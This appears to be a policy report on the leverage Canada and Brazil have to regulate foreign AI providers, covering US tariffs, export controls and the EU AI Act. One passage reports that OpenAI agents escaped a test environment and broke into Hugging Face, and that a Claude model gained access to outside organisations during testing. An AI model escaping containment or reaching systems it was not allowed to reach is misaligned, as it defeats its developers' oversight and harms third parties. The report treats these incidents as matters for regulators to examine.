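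Canada also has a domestic alternative in Cohere. In December 2024 the federal government committed up to C$240 million to help the company secure computing capacity. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and governments, so it could replace the foreign API behind a bank's assistant more easily than it could replace ChatGPT for a student. Leaving Canada would also be much harder for a company with its headquarters and staff in Toronto than for one in San Francisco, though Windscribe's threat shows that it is possible.

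Users can also turn to open-weight models. A hospital in Belo Horizonte that has downloaded Llama can keep using it even if Meta later stops offering it in Brazil, which weakens a provider's threat to leave. But if a strict law pushes users from ChatGPT to downloaded models, they move from a service that a regulator can supervise to models whose developers it can hardly reach.

On this evidence, Canada and Brazil have enough leverage to impose duties that cost little and that a provider can confine to one country. These include clearer notices, local crisis lines, a legal representative and most of the chatbot duties in Bill C-34. Their leverage is less certain for the duty to end conversations about suicide, which a provider might consider bad for users as well as expensive.

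Payments for training data are much more likely to make a provider withhold something, because the precedent could cost it far more than the Brazilian payments themselves. On the broadest reading of article 65 of Bill 2338, a provider that left Brazil would still owe the money, though it would be harder to collect. Brazil could reduce the risk of withholding by accepting a fixed annual sum for a collective of rights holders, as Canada did in its settlement with Google. A developer could budget for that more easily than for an open-ended duty to find and pay every Brazilian writer, but the rights holders would have to agree on how to divide the money.

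## How the United States government changes the balance

The US government may intervene if a Canadian or Brazilian regulator fines an American AI company. It can respond to a rule it dislikes with tariffs on steel, aircraft or sugar, which hurt industries unrelated to AI. It can also stop American companies from supplying their models abroad, even if the companies object. It has used both powers since 2025, although neither Canada nor Brazil has yet passed a general AI law.

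### Two Canadian retreats

Canada's digital services tax would have taken 3 per cent of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, and most of the money would have come from American firms. In June 2025, Donald Trump threatened to suspend all trade negotiations over it. Ottawa rescinded the tax within days, as Geist recounts in *Digital Trade Alignment*.

Rules for streaming services lasted a year longer. Under the Online Streaming Act, the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, had ordered large services to put at least 5 per cent of their Canadian revenue towards Canadian content. *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda* lists the Act among the problems the administration planned to raise in the 2026 review of CUSMA, the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico. In March 2026, House Republicans introduced a bill that would require a US investigation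 of the Act, according to Geist (2026). The Canadian government announced in June that it would cancel the CRTC's ruling, and a court filing in July confirmed that the whole contribution scheme had ended.

Given the timing, American pressure almost certainly ended the tax. The streaming rules also had opponents in Canada and faced a court challenge, so American pressure was probably one of several causes in that case.

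Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, points out in The Canadian Press' *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks* (2026) that CUSMA's exemption for cultural policy lets the United States retaliate automatically when Canada uses it. Supporters of the streaming rules had expected the exemption to protect those rules, but an AI law could hardly rely on it, since a duty to send suicidal users to a crisis line is not cultural policy.

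Despite the two concessions, the United States declined to extend the CUSMA trade agreement on 1 July 2026, which triggered annual reviews (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). Each review gives Washington another chance to object to Canadian laws.

### "Digital trade alignment"

In August 2026 Trump threatened 50 per cent tariffs on US$20 billion of Canadian goods. Less than two hours before they were due to start, he paused them for three days and announced a deal. Smith (2026), in *Negotiators work on fine print of deal that would spare Canada*, reports that the office of US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the deal included "digital trade alignment". Neither government published a text of the deal.

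Barry Appleton, a Toronto trade lawyer, told Smith that the phrase has an established meaning in American trade practice and that Canada had already signed an agreement containing the template. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute called it the opposite of digital sovereignty. She objected to Canada giving up control of its digital rules in exchange for lower tariffs on aluminium and cars.

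Geist expected the deal to bind Canada to its retreats on the tax and streaming, so that a later government could not reverse them. He also expected it to target the Online News Act, because of which Meta still blocks news in Canada, and to restrict requirements to keep data in the country. He thought it possible but unlikely that the deal would cover the age checks in Bill C-34, because the United States has tended to target enacted laws rather than bills.

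A trade deal could limit AI regulation without mentioning it. CUSMA already bars its members from demanding a company's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling software. An exception lets a regulator demand them for a particular investigation. If Bill C-34 passed and an inspector wanted to see the code behind an American chatbot's safety filter, Canada would probably rely on that exception. Geist expected "alignment" to narrow the exceptions to CUSMA's rules on data. If negotiators narrowed the source code exception too, the inspector could lose access to the code without any change to Bill C-34.

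The deal collapsed late on 21 August, and Prime Minister Mark Carney vowed to match the American tariffs "dollar for dollar", according to AFP's *US, Canada fail to reach trade pact to avert Trump tariffs* (2026). Accounts of the cause differ. The Canadian Press reports that Ottawa cited American demands about Canadian content on streaming platforms. Smith (2026), in *The ‘red line’ in U.S. trade talks that sets Canada apart*, reports that the Americans wanted a say in Canada's future trade deals. The Americans may well have made both demands. Greer said the White House had offered Canada "the best deal in the world".

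Talks have since resumed. Carney met Trump for just under 20 minutes at a summit in China on 18 November and described progress as "two steps forward, one step back", according to Percival's *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (2026). Greer was more optimistic that month, judging by the Global News headline *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says*. By early December the two governments had not announced an agreement.

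None of this has stopped Canada's chatbot legislation. The government introduced Bill C-34 the same month it abandoned the streaming rules, and a House committee was hearing witnesses on the bill in November, while the talks continued. That may change once the bill becomes law, because Washington will then have an actual statute to object to. At a July briefing, the US Embassy supported Canada's aim of building its own AI capacity but differed with Ottawa on trust and safety, according to Global News' *U.S. says it supports Canada’s sovereign AI goals, wants more partnership*.

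### Brazil and Section 301

Brazil has faced a more formal process under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets USTR investigate another country's practices and impose tariffs if it finds that they are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. In USTR's announcement of its investigation of Brazil on 15 July 2025, Greer spoke of "attacks on American social media companies". USTR's notice opening the case cited the Brazilian Supreme Court's recent vote to make such companies liable for illegal posts. The same ruling also requires internet companies to keep a representative in Brazil.

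Trump had already threatened Brazil with 50 per cent tariffs on 9 July. Public Citizen's *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043* lists a trade deficit among his stated reasons, but the United States has run a goods trade surplus with Brazil every year since 2008, according to the Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026).

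In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the 50 per cent tariffs because Trump had no authority to impose them under emergency powers. Section 301 gave him another legal basis. On 15 July USTR announced a 25 per cent tariff on certain Brazilian goods. It took effect a week later, with exemptions for coffee, beef and some orange products, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026).

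The digital findings are mainly about courts. USTR (2026) objected to secret orders that made American social media companies remove political content and suspend the profiles of US residents, sometimes worldwide. It also objected to how the orders were enforced, through large fines, restrictions on companies' assets and accounts in Brazil, and in at least one case the shutdown of a site. USTR separately complained that Brazil favours Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, over American competitors. The other findings concerned matters such as ethanol and deforestation, so nobody can tell how much of the tariff is a response to digital rules.

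Cannistra and Lee (2026) note in *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* that USTR made no finding on the Supreme Court's liability ruling or on Brazil's limits on sending personal data abroad. USTR's list of offending practices does not mention AI legislation either, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose funders include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had asked the US government to monitor Bill 2338. The association complained of excessive reporting duties and of payments for Brazilian content used in training, according to Viana (2025) in *A report shows that Trump’s move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech’s*. In July 2026, CCIA (2026) listed "burdensome AI regulation" among the barriers that USTR's findings had not addressed and asked USTR to keep monitoring them.

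Bill 2338 is more vulnerable to US pressure than its absence from USTR's findings suggests. Brazil's courts used fines, frozen accounts and a shutdown to make X obey them in 2024, and Brazil might need the same methods against an AI company that ignored the bill. USTR has already called those methods unreasonable in disputes over social media, and an AI company facing them could ask USTR to apply the same reasoning.

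Brazil has changed little in response. Its Congress passed the child protection statute, Law 15.211, while the investigation was under way, and the video platform Rumble was still suspended when USTR published its findings in June 2026. The Chamber of Deputies also fast-tracked a bill on large digital platforms, despite the objections the U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised in *U.S. Chamber Warns Brazil’s Proposed Digital Platform Legislation Would Harm Consumers*. Bill 2338 has stalled, but no public evidence links the delay to the tariffs.

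The dispute is still growing. USTR (2026) said in July that it remained open to negotiation, but in late November the United States proposed a 10 per cent tariff on Brazilian aircraft and new charges on sugar. Brazil accused the United States of using tariffs to force changes to Pix and digital trade rules, according to Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix*.

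### Sanctions on a judge

The United States also acted against Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who had blocked X and Rumble. On 30 July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned him under a programme for serious human rights abuse and corruption. It accused him of arbitrary detentions and suppressing free expression. The sanctions froze any property he had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with him. The Treasury sanctioned his wife in September.

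The method resembles the one Moraes had used against X, when he froze the accounts of Elon Musk's satellite company Starlink. In each case, a government pressured someone it could not easily reach by acting on businesses within its reach. Brazilian banks with American operations had to consider whether serving Moraes would put those operations at risk.

The Treasury lifted the sanctions on both of them in December 2025. The sanctions had not changed the court's course. In September 2025, Moraes and his colleagues convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro, an ally of Trump, of plotting a coup, and Rumble stayed blocked. The sanctions were unrelated to AI, but an official with savings or family in the United States might still think of them before fining an American chatbot company over its answers.

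### Is regulating large American companies discrimination?

The US government argues that other countries write or enforce digital rules in ways that fall mainly on American companies. Greer accused Brazil of punishing them for refusing to censor political speech. The complaint has some force if Brazil suspends a Florida resident's profile worldwide for a post that is legal in Florida, because Brazil is then deciding what Americans can read in their own country.

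Brazil's government replied that its law applies equally to domestic and foreign companies. It argued that Section 301 does not allow tariffs just because the best-known companies in an industry are American. It also said any company operating abroad must obey local courts and can expect penalties if it refuses. Public Citizen's *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil’s Efforts to Fight Misinformation on Social Media*, a response from an American consumer group, describes the measures as attempts to limit political misinformation and widen access to banking.

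Verheul thinks it is hard to design a digital policy that Washington would accept as non-discriminatory, because so many of the largest companies are American. For example, Bill C-34's user threshold does not mention nationality, but the services most certain to meet it, ChatGPT and Gemini, are both American. A size threshold is still defensible because a chatbot with ten million users can harm more people than one with ten thousand, and the bill would apply to a Canadian chatbot of the same size.

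Parts of Bill 2338 would be harder to defend because they would let regulators set lighter rules to promote Brazil's own technology and special criteria for start-ups that help develop national industry. An American start-up of the same size could fairly call that discrimination. If Brazil based the lighter rules on size and risk alone, it would give up a little industrial policy but remove the best American argument against the bill.

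The table lists what Washington has targeted and what has happened since.

| Measure | Has the US government targeted it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax | Yes | Rescinded in June 2025 |
| Canada's streaming contributions | Yes | Abandoned in June 2026 |
| Canada's Online News Act | Yes | Still law, after reported talks on exempting Meta |
| Bill C-34's chatbot rules | Not in any published demand | Before a House committee |
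| Brazilian court orders to platforms | Yes, with tariffs and sanctions | No known change; sanctions lifted, tariffs in force |
| Brazil's ruling on platform liability | Cited when the investigation opened, but no finding | No known change |
| Bill 2338 | Not in USTR's findings, though CCIA asked | Delayed, with no known link to the tariffs |

Canada has conceded more than Brazil, probably because it has more to lose, with more than 70 per cent of its exports going to the United States. The two rules it gave up also cost American companies money and did little for the safety of Canadians. Payments for training data, such as those in Bill 2338, are therefore a more likely target for retaliation than a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

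Retaliation can weaken a law even if the law stays in force. For the invented company with US$500 million of Canadian revenue, complying was worth US$80 million a year. Ignoring the rule had an expected value of minus US$50 million because the company faced a one-in-five chance of losing US$1 billion. If Ottawa became reluctant to punish American companies during trade talks and that chance fell to one in twenty, ignoring the rule would be worth US$100 million, and the company would stop complying.

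### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also cut off the supply of a model. Anthropic had just widely released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5. It offered Mythos 5 only to selected customers because that model was skilled at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on Friday 12 June that it had taken both models offline to comply with a directive from the Trump administration.

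The directive was an export control meant to keep foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic cut off every customer in the world, including Americans. It may have done this because an online service usually knows a customer's email address and payment card but not their citizenship. A start-up in Recife that had moved its product to Fable 5 that week would have had to move it back to an older model, and neither the start-up nor the Brazilian government could have done anything about it.

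The US government lifted the controls after about two weeks of negotiation. Geist writes in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* that Fable returned worldwide, but only organisations that the US government had approved could use the most powerful version. Anthropic also agreed to give American agencies access to its future frontier models before releasing them to the public. Neither Bill C-34 nor Bill 2338 would give Canadian or Brazilian regulators anything comparable. At about the same time, OpenAI was releasing its newest model to customers whom the US government approved one by one.

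If a model is better than human experts at breaking into computer systems, a government has good reason to keep it from hostile states and criminals. But a ban on all foreign nationals also excludes allies. Canada's cyber defence agency had access to Anthropic's most advanced model before the shutdown. Geist argues that shutting Canada out while relying on it for shared intelligence and continental defence would harm both countries' security.

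Two days after the shutdown, Carney blamed neither Anthropic nor the US government, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said. Geist wanted Canada to use the trade talks to get a legal guarantee that Canadian firms would face the same security requirements as American ones. If Washington refused, he wanted Canada to ask for access ahead of other allies, which would not help Brazil.

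### Threatening to exclude a provider

A regulator's last resort is to threaten to bar a noncompliant provider from the market. American control of supply weakens that threat for two reasons.

First, the market becomes less valuable to the provider. Suppose the invented company expects Washington to interrupt its foreign sales often enough to cost it a fifth of what it gains from Canada, while its compliance costs stay the same. Complying in Canada would then be worth US$50 million a year instead of US$80 million. A reduced product would be worth US$55 million, so the company would switch to it even though Canada had changed nothing. A loss of a fifth is a severe assumption, since the suspension in June lasted only about two weeks.

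The second is that exclusion becomes riskier for the country. If Canada shut out OpenAI, Canadian users could switch to Google or Anthropic, but the US government could restrict those companies too, perhaps in response to the exclusion. A hospital or bank that had already lost one supplier would then lose another. Canadian ministers would have to weigh that risk before threatening exclusion, and OpenAI would know that they had to.

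The same risk strengthens the case for suppliers that the US government does not control. Canada already supports Cohere and open models. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded would still work after a cut-off, although the US government could try to stop American developers from publishing new ones.

Geist doubts that this is enough. Canada cannot outspend the American companies, many organisations cannot rely on open models alone, and he rules out Chinese AI. A Canadian or Brazilian developer would probably also need American-designed chips, which are themselves subject to US export controls. Other suppliers would still help, even with somewhat worse models. A bank that can move its customer-service assistant to Cohere within a week has much less to fear from a shutdown, and so does a regulator thinking of suspending the bank's American provider.

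### The agreement with Europe

Canada has also turned to the European Union. At a summit in Montreal in late October 2026, the two sides finished negotiating a digital trade agreement, Canada's first that is separate from a general trade deal. They have not published the text, which lawyers are still checking. Geist (2026), in *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects the agreement to follow the EU's 2024 agreement with Singapore.

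On that model, Canada and the EU would promise to let data flow between them and not to require companies to store it locally. Neither could force companies to disclose source code, or require prior authorisation for a service just because it is online. These promises would only slightly limit Canada's freedom to regulate European companies, because Bill C-34 would not require chatbot companies to obtain a licence or keep their data in Canada. The source code rule would matter more if Canada later wanted to inspect models routinely, and its effect would depend on the exceptions for regulators.

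The model also excludes broadcasting and audiovisual services, so it would not have prevented the streaming contributions. It does not cover information that governments hold, or that others process for them. Canada could therefore still require federal data to stay on a domestic cloud, a plan that the United States has flagged as a possible trade barrier. The EU refused to negotiate over its own data protection rules, so it would have weak grounds for objecting to strict Canadian ones.

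The agreement would not bind the United States. It could not stop a tariff on Canadian aluminium or require Anthropic to keep Fable running in Toronto. At most, it would give Canadian negotiators a reason to refuse American demands that conflicted with it.

Verheul wants Canada to go further and work out a common position on digital issues with the EU and other allies. Retaliating against all of them would cost Washington more than retaliating against Canada alone. But each country can get relief sooner by settling separately. According to Smith, a University of Calgary study of 19 trade deals Trump has made since last year found that nearly every country had given the United States some say over its economic policies without getting the US tariffs on it fully lifted.

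## How the EU AI Act binds foreign developers, and what it has changed worldwide

The European Union already has the kind of general AI law that Canada abandoned and Brazil is still debating. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect a year later. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those rules with fines since 2 August 2026. Most of the leading developers they cover are American, and Canadians and Brazilians use many of the same models as Europeans. Some EU requirements may therefore affect the models used in Canada and Brazil even without a law in either country.

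### Models on the EU market

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. Brazil's Bill 2338 has no clause on foreign companies. The EU text is in *Article 2*, part of an online copy of the Act maintained by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

The Act uses "placing on the market" in its usual sense of first supply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, the supply must be part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so a free chatbot counts. The definition also specifies the EU market, so an earlier launch in the United States makes no difference. The Brazilian bill leaves open whether an earlier launch abroad matters.

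In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on what counts as supplying a model. A foreign developer can come under the Act by offering its model through an API, a cloud service, an app that contains the model or a public download site. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement. They also cover models that change every few weeks. A model's life begins with its main training run, and the provider's later work on it counts as part of the same model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. An update does not normally create a new model, but the provider has to keep its documents current.

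Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out. It must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a copyright policy;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers who release open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though a provider can try to rebut the presumption. Brazil's Bill 2338 also uses the term "systemic risk" but sets no numerical threshold. Under the Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Canada's Bill C-34 has no similar requirement to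 protect models against theft.

Under a separate rule, the Act applies when an AI system's output is used in the EU. Suppose a recruitment firm in Toronto ranks job applicants with an AI system and emails the ranking to a client in Lyon. The Act covers the firm even if it has never offered the system in Europe. The rule refers to systems, not models, so it would not by itself cover the foreign developer of the underlying model.

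It is also unclear how much the firm must know. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), a commentary on a late draft of the Act in the legal journal *Data Protection Ireland*, points out that the preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. The article itself requires only that someone uses it there. If a client in Montréal forwarded the ranking to Lyon without telling the firm, the firm would be covered under the article's wording but not under the preamble's. The article is binding, but courts use the preamble to interpret it, and a judge might well hesitate to penalise a firm for an email it knew nothing about.

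### A foreign model inside someone else's product

If a software company in Lisbon uses an API to build an assistant for lawyers on a Californian company's model, the Californian company is the provider of the model and the Lisbon company is the provider of the system. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that each has its own duties. The Californian company must tell the Lisbon company enough about the model's abilities and limits to let the Lisbon company meet its own obligations. If it does not, the Lisbon company can report it through a special channel described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

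The case is harder if access to the model is sold outside Europe. A Toronto start-up might buy access to the Californian model, build a product on it and sell the product in Germany. The Commission's guidelines treat the Californian company as having placed its model on the EU market, unless it has clearly ruled out use of the model there, including inside other companies' products. If the company has ruled that out, the start-up becomes the provider of the model and would have to document training it did not carry out and probably knows little about. In practice, the start-up would have to choose another model or stay out of Germany.

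The rules also cover developers that offer only a finished chatbot. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available. The model behind ChatGPT would therefore count even if OpenAI offered Europeans only the chatbot.

Companies that adapt a model rarely take over the developer's duties. Under the guidelines, which PYMNTS quotes, they do so only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. A clinic that adapts Llama for diagnosis would use far less than that.

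Different rules apply to the clinic's finished system. If a company gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, the Act makes that company the provider of a high-risk system. The provider's duties therefore fall on the recruiter rather than the developer of its chatbot, a question that Bill 2338 leaves open.

### The representative

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the requirement on its website under the title *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative keeps the technical documents and responds to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt unless the model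 poses systemic risk.

Under *Article 54*, reproduced on euaiact.com, the representative must also resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and must immediately tell the AI Office why. A resignation would therefore alert the regulator and leave the provider without the representative it is legally required to have.

Article 54 does not require the representative to pay the provider's fines. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court went further in 2025, when it required internet companies to keep a representative with the power to pay such fines. The European rule gives the regulator less assurance of payment, but specialist firms are more willing to act as representatives when they are not liable for the provider's fines.

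### Training in Texas under European copyright rules

The Canadian authors' claim in *Clare* failed because Meta had trained its models in the United States. The EU tries to get around that limit by regulating the model instead of the copying. It requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting opt-outs. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically, unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website.

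The Act's preamble extends this duty to training abroad. Under the European Commission's *Recital 106*, providers should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying took place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that this is meant to stop developers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training where copyright law is weaker.

MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes the tension between this recital and the territorial nature of copyright. A developer can argue that copying a French novel in Texas does not break EU copyright law, so a policy of complying with that law need not cover it. It can add that a preamble cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. The Commission can answer that the EU often sets conditions on how foreigners make products they sell in Europe. For instance,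 the EU bans beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, even if the farmer treated them legally. That answer seems better, but the developer's second point has some force because article 53 itself does not mention training abroad.

Even on the Commission's reading, the French novelist would gain less than a Brazilian novelist might under Bill 2338. The French novelist could opt out and complain to the AI Office if a developer ignored her opt-out, but article 53 would not entitle her to payment or damages.

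### What the Commission can do

The Commission can first demand information and then, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can appoint independent experts and get access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, on how providers must give this access and how they can defend themselves before they are fined.

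The Commission can then request that a provider comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. Grounds for a fine include refusing such a request, withholding information and refusing access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the same as for a violation of Bill C-34.

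These measures still depend on the provider's cooperation. If an AI system, as distinct from the model inside it, poses a serious risk, EU product-safety law gives authorities a last resort: they can require internet companies to restrict access to the website that offers it. This power is better suited to dangerous toys sold online than to a chatbot with a hundred million users, and using it would be a drastic step.

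Like Canada, the Commission cannot collect a fine through an American court, but it is better placed to enforce one in Europe, where OpenAI and Anthropic both serve customers through Irish companies. A shortage of staff may limit enforcement more than the law does. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when the Commission answered a question about its capacity (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A single leading laboratory has far more people working on its models. The Act also gives providers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so the Commission cannot yet enforce the rules against all models.

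### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) notes that such requests are a preliminary step and do not mean the Commission has opened an investigation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. His firm represents model providers, so he saw this at first hand but also has clients to reassure.

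OpenAI and Anthropic faced closer questioning because of two incidents that summer. OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A Claude model gained access to three outside organisations during Anthropic's testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient. On 9 October the European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts about models that had escaped their developers' control.

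*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission later asked the companies for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and any signs that newer models are harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On the record, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies.

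Both incidents happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case rely on Article 2, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. A company that has not yet offered a model to anyone in Europe is arguably not yet its provider under the Act.

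The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This exception probably does not help the Commission because, although OpenAI's agents were on the internet, nobody at OpenAI intended them to break into Hugging Face.

The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale, because the testing did not then take place before the model reached the market. The Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from a model's development as well as its use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter similarly think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the model was unreleased, the companies have the stronger case. The EU would then have the same gap as Bill C-34, which does not apply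 to a model that stays inside the laboratory.

### When rules spread beyond Europe

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules to other countries the "Brussels effect". The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several, and de jure when other governments copy the rules. Bradford argues that it depends on five conditions. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate it and the will to set strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for Europe.

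Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this reasoning to the Commission's original proposal for the Act. They expected parts of it to have both kinds of effect, and thought the de facto kind most likely among large American companies selling high-risk systems. Much depended on how early in production a company would have to separate its European version. If a rule affects training, a separate version means paying for training twice, whereas a company can add an on-screen label for European users at the end.

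Part of that forecast cannot be tested yet. The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The original proposal also lacked the separate chapter on general-purpose models, which is now the part of the Act that matters most to frontier developers.

The first four conditions largely hold for these developers, though the AI Office's small staff is a weakness. The fifth is only partly true. Training a separate frontier model for Europe and guarding the weights of two models instead of one would both be enormously expensive, but developers can switch off a feature for accounts in France with very little work.

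### Who signed the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a recognised way to meet the Act's model rules. Independent experts wrote it in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. Companies that follow it define unacceptable risks in advance, test for them, involve outside evaluators and report to the AI Office before releasing a model.

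Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed the Code within a few weeks, as did Canada's Cohere, which faces the same European rules as its American rivals. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

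Most leading developers signed the Code, which suggests that they considered Europe worth the effort of complying. This does not establish a Brussels effect, because a company could keep every promise in the Code for Europe and do less elsewhere. Meta refused to sign, so it does not have to follow the Code's details, but it must still show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

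xAI resisted the copyright chapter more than the safety chapter, perhaps because complying with the copyright chapter would be a greater burden. xAI already had a draft safety policy, but respecting every opt-out could remove valuable text from its training data.

### Safety frameworks before and after the Act

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anyone in Canada or Brazil can read these documents, but most are older than the EU's model rules, so they are not strong evidence of a Brussels effect. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of this kind.

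The EU's Code cannot explain Meta's framework, which the company published in February 2025, five months before it refused to sign the Code. The companies knew that European rules were coming, and some may have wanted to show that they could regulate themselves. That expectation may have influenced them, but much less than a legal duty would.

California has since made such documents compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its main duties on those with over US$500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is only US$1 million per violation, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters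 in California, so the state does not face the difficulty that Canada or Brazil would have in reaching them.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to impose similar duties from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Under the European Code, a company sends its full framework and its report on each model to the AI Office, and publishes a summary only where this helps to reduce systemic risk. The Californian law requires publication. If a Canadian researcher can read a developer's framework in 2026, this is therefore probably due more to the Californian law than to the Code. The EU mostly adds oversight that the researcher cannot see, such as questions from the AI Office and access for its evaluators.

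The table compares practices that affect users everywhere.

| Practice | Before the EU's model rules applied | Required by US state law | What the EU probably added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety framework | Common among leading developers | California since January 2026; New York from January 2027 | Scrutiny by the AI Office and more detail |
| Public report on a new model | Common, though uneven | California since January 2026 | A fuller report that only the AI Office sees |
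| Summary of training content | Rare in any useful detail | California since January 2026, under a separate law | A common template |
| Respect for copyright opt-outs | Some developers, under their own rules | No | A legal duty, with some doubt about training abroad |

These causes are hard to separate completely, because Californian legislators finished their bill soon after the Code appeared and both texts drew on the same voluntary commitments. If California borrowed from the EU, some of the EU's influence has reached Canadians through California.

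### Training-data summaries

The EU has a stronger claim to have changed what developers publish about training data. The Act requires them to publish a summary of that data, and the Commission has published a template with headings for public datasets, licensed material, scraped websites and user data. People outside the EU can also read a summary posted on a company's website. A songwriter in Recife could use it to find out which kinds of source a developer relied on, though not whether it copied her songs.

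In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major developers were slow to comply and that their disclosures remained vague. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, and older models still had more than a year and a half to comply, so summaries published after August 2026 will be a fairer test.

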